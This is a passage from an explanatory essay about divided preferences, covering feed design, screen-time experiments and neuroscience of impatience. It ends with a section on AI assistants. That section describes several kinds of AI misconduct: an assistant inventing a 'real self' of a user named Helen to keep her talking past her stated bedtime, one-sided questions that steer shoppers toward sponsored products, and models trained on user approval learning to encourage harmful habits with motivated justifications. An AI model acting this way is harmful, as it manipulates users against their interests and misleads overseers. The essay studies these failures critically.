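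Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. They use a model to explain how even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could make the host's mistake.

### Two systems sharing one user

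The model divides a user into two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and wants to see a certain amount of content and then do something else. Psychologists disagree about whether the mind has two such systems, but Kleinberg and colleagues use the names only as labels.

After each item, the user follows this rule:

1. If the item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants.
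2. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. It stays if it still wants more and leaves if it has had enough.

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place.

Let *v* be what an item is worth to system 2 while it still wants more, and *W* what the user could have gained by spending that time on something else. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 still wants more. Each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1, which the paper calls its "moreishness". Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost *W*. On average:

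items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the extra items the user watched because system 1 was hooked.

Let *v* be 2 and *W* be 1, and compare Tom with another user, Vera:

| | *q* | *p* | Items system 2 wanted | Extra items | Total | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
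| Vera | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Tom | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 − 9 = −7 |

Their averages match because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. For example, both stop after a single item 5 percent of the time. The company could time a thousand sessions of each and still have no way to tell them apart.

System 2 takes system 1's behavior into account, so it would not knowingly open an app that left Tom worse off. Tom must have misjudged how hooked he would get, or ended up in the app without deciding to, perhaps through a video a friend sent him. If he thought *p* was 0.5, he expected a gain of 2 − 1 = 1, so opening the app seemed worthwhile.

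Vera has accurate foresight, so her welfare can fall to zero but not below it. Suppose the company makes her videos steadily more moreish and changes nothing else. Her average session grows from 11 items to 20 while her welfare falls from 9 to 0, and if *p* rises any further, she quits. A company that measured only viewing time would see steady improvement until then. But if funnier videos are both more moreish and worth more to system 2, viewing time and welfare can rise together for a while.

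### Other explanations of Tom's regret

Tom may instead consist of successive selves. His evening self wants to watch every one of those videos, so he is never on autopilot. His morning self is tired and wishes he had gone to bed. Or he may have a single self who enjoys scrolling until one in the morning, thinks it is worth the tiredness, and says he regrets it because people expect him to.

These explanations imply different goals for the company. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right about Tom, the company should raise system 2's welfare, which means showing him fewer of the videos that keep him watching after he has had enough. If he has successive selves, the company must first choose which one to serve. Viewing time is a reasonable measure of what the evening self wants, but the morning self's opinion would have to come from ratings collected the next day. If he has a single self who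 only says that he regrets it, the company should maximize viewing time and ignore his complaints.

Further data could help to separate the three:

| Evidence | Systems 1 and 2 | Evening and morning selves | One self who voices expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forced pause at midnight | he leaves | he carries on | he carries on |
| A rating just after the session | low | high | high, if he thinks it is private |
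| Deliberate returns to the app | rare, once he knows how sessions go | every evening | frequent |
| An offer of a time limit, for a fee | he pays | he pays, if the offer comes in the morning | he refuses |
| A choice of tonight's viewing time, made in advance | short | short, if he chooses in the morning | as long as usual |

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several of these tests. For example, if users often leave right after a suggested break, the content is probably moreish. Ratings would also distinguish Tom from Vera, because in the example above a ten-item session is worth about 7.6 to Vera and −5.6 to Tom, and longer sessions are better for her and worse for him.

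The pause is the most direct way to tell the two-systems explanation from the two-selves one, but it isn't decisive. Someone who believes in successive selves could say that a new self takes over during a pause of a few minutes, much as the sleeper's selves could change with sleepiness instead of the time of day.

### People who pay to be locked out

The best evidence on time limits comes from a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app, starting the next day, and in most cases could not override them immediately.

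Limits were optional, but 89 percent of the group set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such a limit in the final three weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, although about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, or 20 cents a day.

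This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who complains about scrolling secretly approves of it. But the idea may be true of some people, since 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had less effect. Acland and Chow (2025) found in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* that only about a quarter of players used voluntary limits on an online game.

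ScienceAlert reported on a 2026 experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues in which 149 volunteers tried to reduce their phone use over 35 days. Those who chose their own target reduced it more on average. If people cut back just to please researchers, which is another possible explanation, a target assigned by researchers should have worked as well.

Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 12 minutes a day lower in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that scrolling is partly a habit, which weakens the case for treating a return to the app as a deliberate choice.

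*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of daily use, or 31 percent. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because the model includes habits, through which overuse today leads to more use later. The estimate ranges from under 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of people to over 100 minutes for 13 percent.

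People as badly off as Tom seem to be uncommon. Tom has to badly underestimate his viewing, but people without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4 percent. Access to limits raised a measure of well-being by just 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, a 2026 trial, tested an app that cut use of people's most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day but did not significantly reduce problematic social media use.

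We can't tell from the experiment on limits whether people have two systems or successive selves. Allcott and colleagues say that people have a self-control problem if they consume more today than they would have chosen in advance, which is true of Tom on both accounts. In ongoing work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, they are studying a more relevant feature of the experiment. Some people who reached a limit could extend it at once, while others first had to wait two, five or twenty minutes. If a two-minute wait is enough to make someone stop, a brief impulse is a more natural explanation than a self that lasts all evening.

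### Feeds that follow what people say

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what people engage with to what they say they want to see. In February 2023, the researchers collected tweets for 806 Twitter users. Each user's set combined the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

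Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and its full selection contained more anger and more hostility toward the other political side. So engagement and stated preference conflicted little in general, but more clearly over politics.

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a feed for each user from the same pool of about twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a system 2 preference. If so, a company that served only system 2 would not necessarily make its users more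 open-minded. But the pool was small and may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

In a 2026 study of X (formerly Twitter), Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values and examined their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. One reason is that people respond to posts that anger them. But they may not be responding on impulse, since someone can calmly decide to argue with a post they dislike.

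Pressure to give respectable answers could also produce this kind of gap. To reduce that pressure, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange a news feed for an imagined person. Their feeds resembled the feed that maximized engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. This makes it less likely that participants were just trying to look good, but they may not want to read what they chose for someone else.

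The way researchers ask people what they want also affects the results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48 percent of the time and the baseline feed 29 percent of the time. When people specified their wishes through a structured manual process, the figures were 33 and 28 percent. A company that follows stated preferences therefore also has to choose which method people use to state them.

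Serving these preferences does not have to reduce engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a ranking system that learns from surveys asking how well a video matches the user's interests. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month experiment in which a feed that gave extreme users less prominence reduced exposure to toxic posts without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. Both results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' point that viewing time and welfare conflict only for some content.

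But Meta's question appears while people are still using the app. If Tom has successive selves, his evening self answers it and may give good ratings even if his morning self regrets the scrolling. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) instead asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their answers predicted whether they came back the next day better than engagement or other survey questions did. Even so, Tom might correctly predict that he will return tomorrow night and still wish he wouldn't.

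The same difficulty could arise with AI chatbots. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives the hypothetical example of a user whose system 2 decides whether to start a conversation with a therapy chatbot and whose system 1 determines how long it lasts. For a student using a tutoring chatbot, a longer conversation may be better. But if long conversations don't help the user, an algorithm that learns from their length will be wrong about what helps, and system 2 can correct it only by starting fewer conversations.

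### Whether a survey reaches the real Tom

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the actual ones. A company that treats survey answers as the true self's preferences makes the same choice. Critics can object that this assumes the split that the surveys are supposed to reveal. Tom's survey answer is also a piece of his behavior, and it might come from a reflective system, a tired morning self or a wish to sound sensible.

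One reply is that different kinds of evidence can support the same conclusion. In the experiment on time limits, people who set stricter limits also tended to value the limits and the payments more, report more signs of addiction and say they wanted to use their phones less. They might have answered the survey that way to sound sensible, but that doesn't easily explain why they would also give up money and keep their limits for weeks.

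This agreement is a good reply to the claim that all the regret is for show. It is a much weaker argument for system 2 over a morning self, because a morning self would set the same limits, pay the same amount and give the same answers. It also doesn't show whose preferences should count, because most of these measures, like the dieter's choice of menu, record what people want in advance.

Courts may soon have to answer this question. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing addictive features, which users would reject if they chose in advance, from features that are merely engaging. A court could apply this test to autoplay without deciding whether Tom has two systems or successive selves, because he might reject autoplay at breakfast under either description.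 But if he does have an evening self, the test doesn't count that self's preferences.

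## Brain scans of people choosing between money now and money later

Tom's viewing records, ratings and time limits are all part of his behavior, so they can't distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same behavior. Brain scans offer a different kind of evidence, because a scanner might detect two systems in the brain that put different values on the same reward. Researchers have looked for such systems mainly by having people choose between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later.

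People's choices between such sums suggest a conflict. Someone may take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but prefer $11 in a year and a day to $10 in a year. Economists often describe this with two discounts:

value now of a reward *u* after *t* days = β × δᵗ × *u*, or just *u* if the reward is immediate

The first discount, β, reduces every delayed reward by the same fraction, however long the wait. The second, δ, reduces a reward a little more for each day of delay. The dieter who valued everything later at half, and so ate the cake they had planned to skip, had a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. A single self could value money this way, but the formula also looks like a combination of two parts, one that cares only about now and one that looks ahead.

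### Two systems

In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues tested whether each discount comes from its own brain system. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the dates from the same day to six weeks later. Each participant received the money from one of their choices, picked at random. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where neurons are more active.

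Two groups of brain areas stood out:

- Some areas were more active when one of the sums was available that day. They included the ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain and responds to rewards, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. They responded about equally whether the earlier sum was two weeks or a month away.
- Other areas, including the lateral prefrontal cortex and parts of the parietal cortex, were active for every choice regardless of the delay, and more active when the choice was difficult.

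When people turned down money available that day to get more later, the second group was more active than the first. When they took the money, the two groups were about equally active. McClure and colleagues concluded that the first group produces β and the second produces δ, and compared the two groups to the grasshopper and the ant in Aesop's fable.

### One signal

Three years later, Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, reached a different conclusion using the same kind of scanner. *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* (Glimcher, Kable and Louie, 2007) describes the experiment. Ten people each made between 576 and 720 choices between $20 immediately and a larger sum six hours to six months later. The researchers paid them by loading debit cards on the promised day.

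The researchers used each participant's choices to calculate how much money at each of six delays that person valued the same as $20 now, which gave a discount curve for each participant. The most impatient participant discounted the future more than ten times as steeply as the most patient one. The researchers then looked for brain activity that followed each person's curve, and found it in the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, the same areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the grasshopper.

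Both results can be correct. Suppose a brain area's activity just tracks how much a reward is worth to a person, and $20 is worth $11.80 to that person if it comes in two weeks and $8 if it comes in a month. The area will be most active when the money is available today, and its activity will fall more than twice as much between today and two weeks as between two weeks and a month. An observer could easily mistake this pattern for a special response to immediate rewards.

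McClure and colleagues had tried to exclude this possibility by subtracting the effect of value from their data, but they assumed that everyone discounts at a constant rate of 7.5 percent a week. Most people's discount curves are steeper at the beginning than a constant rate predicts, so the subtraction may have left some of the effect in the data.

Glimcher and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Suppose someone values $40 in a month the same as $20 now. If this is a compromise between two systems, an impatient one might value the $40 at $8 and a patient one at $32. Activity in some brain areas should then fall faster as the delay grows than the person's choices imply, and activity in others should fall more slowly. But the researchers found that activity in all three areas they describe followed the curve that the person's choices implied.

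This is good evidence against an impetuous self in the ventral striatum, though it comes from only ten people. It is weaker evidence against two parts in general, since the parts could value the options elsewhere in the brain and combine their values before the result reaches these areas. Kable and Glimcher themselves describe a few valuation areas as a "final common pathway" to choice in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (2010). A pathway that carries the combined value would show a single curve even if several parts contributed to it.

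### Moving every reward back by two months

A second experiment tested the formula more directly. Glimcher and colleagues gave a new group the original choices, mixed with others in which no reward came for at least 60 days. According to the formula, people should be more patient about the delayed choices. If β is 0.5 and δ is almost 1, someone takes $20 now over $30 in a month, because the $30 is worth only $15 to them. If both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, they are worth $10 and $15, so the person waits for the $30.

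The participants were no more patient when the earliest money was two months away than when it was available at once, and their curves were just as steep at the start. They seemed to want money as soon as possible, whether that meant today or in two months. The researchers also found no brain area that acted like an impetuous self by becoming active only when a choice included immediate money.

This result removes one of the main reasons for believing in two selves, at least for these participants, because someone who is equally impatient about both sets of choices doesn't plan to wait and then change their mind. But someone who believes in parts could still replace the part that wants money now with one that wants whichever payment comes first. That part would be active in both sets of choices, so checking whether it is absent from one of them doesn't test this version.

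The economists Gul and Pesendorfer, who modeled a dieter paying to avoid temptation, have argued that no discovery about the brain can refute a theory that is only about choices. Glimcher and colleagues agree, but think it unwise to ignore evidence that could help explain those choices. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument protects their formulas, but not the claim that a person really contains two parts, because that claim is about more than choices.

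### What later researchers found

Later studies have not settled which account is right. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, which combines the results of many scanning experiments, found that choosing the smaller, sooner reward activated largely the same areas as those that track value. This fits the single-signal account. It found no area that was consistently more active when people chose the larger, later reward, so it did not locate a patient self. However, comparing the two choices might not reveal a patient system that is active during both, like the one McClure and colleagues described.

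*Delay discounting without decision-making* supports the idea that some brain areas respond specially to immediate rewards. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not differ between rewards that were 10 and 100 days away. The person who values $20 in two weeks at $11.80 would value $20 at about $13 if it were 10 days away and $3 if it were 100 days away, so activity that tracked value should have differed. But participants didn't have to choose anything, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have ignored the difference between the two delays.

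*Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* presents both views as serious possibilities. It cites evidence that when people choose between foods, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines how tasty a food is with how healthy it is. We would expect this kind of combining in a thirsty man who weighs relief against harm, but also in one whose reason and appetite reach a joint decision, because two parts that pool their preferences need somewhere to pool them.

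The number of brain systems involved in a choice doesn't establish the number of parts either. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a model by Frost and McNaughton with five systems, which identify objects, retrieve memories, calculate value, compare the options and move the body. Only the third assigns values, so a person with all five systems could still have just one part with preferences.

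According to the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, researchers disagree about what each region contributes to such choices. Some still use the older theory of two systems, which *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards*, a study of electrical activity in the brain, calls a parsimonious explanation of impatience. Yet a single self could overestimate time and therefore value future rewards less, which is the effect named in the study's title.

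### Features that don't come in pairs

Psychologists have separate reasons to doubt the two systems. System 1 is usually described as unconscious, effortless, unintentional and uncontrollable, and system 2 as the opposite in all four respects. Four features that can each be present or absent could combine in 16 ways, but this account allows only two. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question both the coherence of such theories and the evidence for them. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that nobody has shown that the four features occur together, and that there are good reasons to think they don't.

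*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes one of their examples, a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5 cents. This first thought is uncontrollable, in that no experiment has made people start from another number. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to people trying to solve the puzzle. The same process therefore has one feature from each system.

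Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues replied that a theory of two types of thinking needs only one defining feature, such as whether a process runs on its own once something triggers it, and that the other features don't have to match. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature unrelated to anything else would predict nothing. They also quoted passages in which Pennycook and his colleagues describe one type as fast and effortless and the other as slow and demanding. Pennycook and his colleagues can keep their distinction, since some processes surely run on their own, but they can't use it to infer that a quick decision was unintended.

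Even if the four features went together, they would describe how people think, not what they want. An ex-smoker may refuse a cigarette automatically after years of practice, then carefully plan a trip to buy a pack. The fast process then serves health and the slow one serves the craving. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this problem because they define their two systems by what each does in their model of scrolling, but so defined, the model isn't supported by evidence about fast and slow thinking.

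### Seeing the mechanism without the labels

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that a person's whole policy doesn't reveal their wants, has also asked whether looking inside would help. He distinguishes three levels of access to an agent such as a robot:

1. With *black-box* access, an observer can see what the robot does in any situation, but not how.
2. With *white-box* access, the observer can also follow the program step by step and see how its modules connect, but the modules have no meaningful names.
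3. With *structured white-box* access, the modules also have correct labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Seeing only a program's inputs and outputs doesn't determine the program, since a programmer can always add steps that have no effect. Armstrong thinks that preferring simple programs works well for this problem, but it doesn't settle how to label a program's parts. Suppose two modules both receive information and both feed into a third, which chooses an action. We could call the first "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, and the diagram of their connections would be the same. If a label only had to fit the diagram, any word would do, including "Tuna".

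We could also redraw the boundaries so that "beliefs" and "preferences" are just wires that pass information along and everything else is the action selector. This is simpler than a sensible division because we don't have to specify where the modules begin and end. It is also nearly equivalent to using the planner that produces the gambler's policy regardless of what he wants.

The sleeper with the alarm clock shows how little the mechanism might settle. Suppose a surgeon opened the sleeper's head and found exactly three modules:

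| What the module does | With two parts | With a single self |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the number 5 | a planner that wants to get up | a record of what getting up is worth |
| Sends *s*, the level of sleepiness | an appetite that wants to stay in bed | a gauge of how tired the body is |
| Picks the action with the larger number | a contest between the parts | the person deciding |

The surgeon would know every step from the alarm to the snoring. But whether the second module wants sleep or only measures tiredness depends on what counts as wanting, and the surgeon couldn't determine that by examining the three modules.

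One commenter on Armstrong's post raised the further possibility that no module corresponds to preferences at all. A program might contain quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and its preferences might be a function of all four that observers calculate but the program doesn't. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, and that people interpret one another in the same way. He added that preferences might still turn out to be a natural way to describe the robot, once someone has worked out what they are.

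Another commenter defended simplicity with an example from hockey, where the teams change ends after the first period. If a description separates what a team wants from how it plays, only the net it attacks has to be revised, while a description that mixes the two has to be rewritten from scratch. This is a good reason to expect a useful description of behavior to mention goals. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't be the one that best separates preferences from everything else, but he accepted that this is partly an empirical question.

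His solution is to add assumptions about what the labels mean. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting indicate anger. With enough such assumptions, few labelings would remain. People have to supply these assumptions, because closer observation only reveals more detail about the mechanism. McClure and colleagues made such an assumption when they supposed that their first system, once active, almost always favors the earlier reward.

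### Networks with nothing hidden

A scanner gives only a blurred view of the brain. Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, so they can check whether a perfect view would leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on simple logic problems and counted how many explanations of each network passed the field's usual tests.

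The main example is a network that computes XOR. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one is 1. A network could do this through several different sequences of steps. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. An explanation has to specify which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

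This network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers explained it in two ways:

- They first looked for circuits, pieces of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is gone. They found 85. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
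- They also started from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that might hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed the activity of those neurons and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. With the first method, no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several problems at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding problems beyond four did not reduce it further.

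Some of the 85 circuits may not be competing explanations, because a network can contain spare copies of a mechanism, and a full description would include all of them. But spare copies don't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations. The second method is also harder to dismiss, because it tests what happens when researchers interfere with the network, and two different algorithms passed that test.

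Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Another is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They are more hopeful about stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny compared with language models, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

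The aim was only to identify the logical steps these networks take, not to find wants in them. That should be easier than identifying which part of a person wants to get up.

### What damage and stimulation can show

Evidence from the brain can still rule out many decompositions, especially when researchers interfere with the brain as well as observe it. Two decompositions of the same person may predict the same ordinary choices but different behavior if a particular brain area stops working. Disrupting that area could then distinguish between them.

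People with damage to the prefrontal cortex from surgery, accidents or strokes are often more strongly influenced by immediate rewards and worse at planning. They still want things, so whatever helps people wait must be at least partly separate from whatever makes rewards attractive. In *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, researchers used magnetic pulses to interfere with an area toward the back of the brain in healthy people, which changed how they discounted later rewards. The researchers think this area helps people focus on their own future and may influence the value signals in the striatum. These findings don't fit an account in which one indivisible process produces both wanting and waiting.

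But a separate process that helps people wait need not have its own preferences. McClure and colleagues considered whether the lateral prefrontal cortex suppresses impulses, as a planner restrains a doer, or helps people picture future benefits. They preferred the second explanation because the area was active even when both rewards were weeks away and there was little impulse to suppress. On that account, someone with a damaged prefrontal cortex resembles Schelling's sleeper, who can't yet picture what being late will be like.

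This matters to the family of a man who starts spending his savings after a stroke. If the stroke destroyed a farsighted part of him, no remaining part wants to keep the savings, and relatives who take away his bank card are enforcing the wishes of a part that no longer exists. If he is a single self who still wants a comfortable old age but can no longer imagine it, they are helping him get what he wants. His doctors could map the damage exactly and still not know which description is correct.

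## An assistant that picks the part it serves

The stroke patient's relatives may honestly not know which description of him is right. An AI assistant told to do what its user really wants has the same problem, and the company that runs it may earn more if the assistant acts on one description of the user rather than another.

Suppose Helen talks to an AI assistant most evenings. She has told it she wants to stop at eleven to get enough sleep. If it asks her one more question at eleven, she keeps talking 3 nights out of 10. The company that runs the assistant earns more from longer conversations. It is now eleven, and the assistant can either say good night or ask another question.

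### Working backward from the action

The assistant could defend asking the question in four steps:

1. Pick the action. Another question may keep Helen talking.
2. Posit a part that wants it. Helen has a part that longs for company, which would stay on 9 nights out of 10.
3. Add parts until the model fits her record. The first part alone predicts far too many late nights, so add a second that would leave on 49 nights out of 50. If they have equal weights and combine by logarithmic pooling, the odds of staying are √(9 × 1/49), or 3 to 7, which matches her record exactly. The second part also explains why she asked to stop at eleven.
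4. Call the favored part authentic. The longing for company is the real Helen, and the other part just repeats what people are supposed to say about sleep.

Steps 2 and 3 are always possible for someone who sometimes stays and sometimes leaves, just as we could always describe the person with the free evenings as having a part that wants to go to bed.

Step 4 determines what happens to Helen, but nothing she does can test whether it is right. Suppose the company switches to a flat monthly fee, so that long conversations cost it money. The assistant can keep the same two parts and swap their labels, calling the wish for sleep the real Helen and the longing for company a compulsion. It would then end the conversation so that she can sleep.

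The first account could still be true, because lonely people do say they ought to go to bed. But the assistant would have had an equally good account of the opposite action, so having an account is no evidence that Helen wants to keep talking.

*The self-unalignment problem* gives a more elaborate example, in which a user asks an assistant to choose a nice holiday destination for a couple. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue and concludes that the user secretly wants to break up, so it books somewhere horrible to start a fight.

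The same essay reinterprets a famous conversation in which Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people saw this as a failure, but the reporter arguably wanted a shocking story, which Sydney gave him. Without calling Sydney a good assistant, the essay concludes that if nobody has specified how an AI system should handle a divided person, almost anything the system does will count as aligned under some definition.

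### Questions that favor one part

So far, the assistant has only reinterpreted Helen's record, but it can also influence what goes into the record. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit distinguishes four things that aligning an AI system with a divided person could mean:

1. The system follows what the whole mind puts out, without asking the person anything. Only the result of the inner combining rule then has a voice.
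2. The system follows what the mind puts out, but also asks questions.
3. The system aligns with the whole person, including the combining rule. For example, developers might train a neural network on a large amount of human data to predict what the person would want or approve of.
4. The system tries to do what the person wants it to do, and has to work out for itself what that means.

Kulveit's warning that well-chosen questions can favor some parts applies to the second. The first can turn into the second, because a system that learns from people's reactions can act to get a reaction from a particular part. With the third, if developers make the copied mind more capable, some parts may grow faster than others and upset the original balance. With the fourth, the system might settle on serving a part that approves of being served, and there might be more than one such part.

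*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how a truthful answer to a one-sided question can mislead. Two simulated shoppers are choosing between two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better on another feature, and they score the same on battery life. One shopper cares most about comfort. The other cares most about the feature on which A is better, but more about comfort than battery life. An assistant asks both whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both truthfully answer comfort, and the assistant recommends B to both, although A would suit the second shopper much better. An auditor who saw the products, the question, the answer and the recommendation could not tell which shopper had given the answer.

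Li then ran 40 test cases with simulated shoppers. After neutral questions, a language model recommended the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. When Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not its rival's, the rate rose to 70 percent. But when Li told the questioner only that the platform would benefit from a sale and that it should remain helpful, no recommendation changed.

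Helen's assistant could ask whether she would rather feel heard or answer her email, without mentioning sleep. If she says she would rather feel heard, the assistant has a sincere statement from the part it favors.

### Changing Helen to fit the model

The assistant could also make its model of Helen true by changing what she wants. If nightly conversations gradually replace her friends, she may come to prefer the assistant's company to sleep.

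| What the assistant does | What it changes | What Helen's record looks like |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the model after the action | only its account of Helen | the same as before |
| asks one-sided questions | which of her wants she expresses | true answers that leave something out |
| influences what she wants | Helen | a better and better fit to the model |

Questions can also change people. *Beyond expert users* (2026), a study of a simulated shopping task, counts some participants as having formed a preference about a sweater only after seeing material about it. That may help someone who knows little about sweaters, but it means that an answer doesn't always reflect what the person already wanted.

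In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) call it "social reward hacking" when an AI system uses social cues to shape people's preferences in ways that serve its short-term objective, such as longer conversations, over their long-term well-being. They think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people at least know how to look for deliberate manipulation.

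### How training could produce the excuse

An assistant could come to deceive Helen without anyone designing it to. If developers reward longer conversations, training will favor whatever reasoning tends to lead the assistant to ask another question, such as "part of her wants company."

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed something similar with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to earn users' approval in settings that included conversations about personal problems. Some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage these users, even when they made up only 2 percent of the total, while giving the others sensible advice.

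The researchers then had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. Training had rewarded only the answers, not written reasoning. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for conclusions they already favor. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer.

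Language models don't seem to reason this way in every setting. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models. Without an assigned persona, the models did not show the human pattern. This makes it more plausible that the excuses in the earlier experiment came from the training, though that experiment measured something different.

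### Learning that the learner can bias

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn what to want while already acting on it. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks. The child's situation depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child knows beforehand | What asking does | Term |
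|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | The child picks a career by picking a parent | riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides | unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | The child discovers a fact | uninfluenceable |

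A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change what it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the learner's control determine the right reward function, so the learner's actions can only help it discover that function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the middle row shows.

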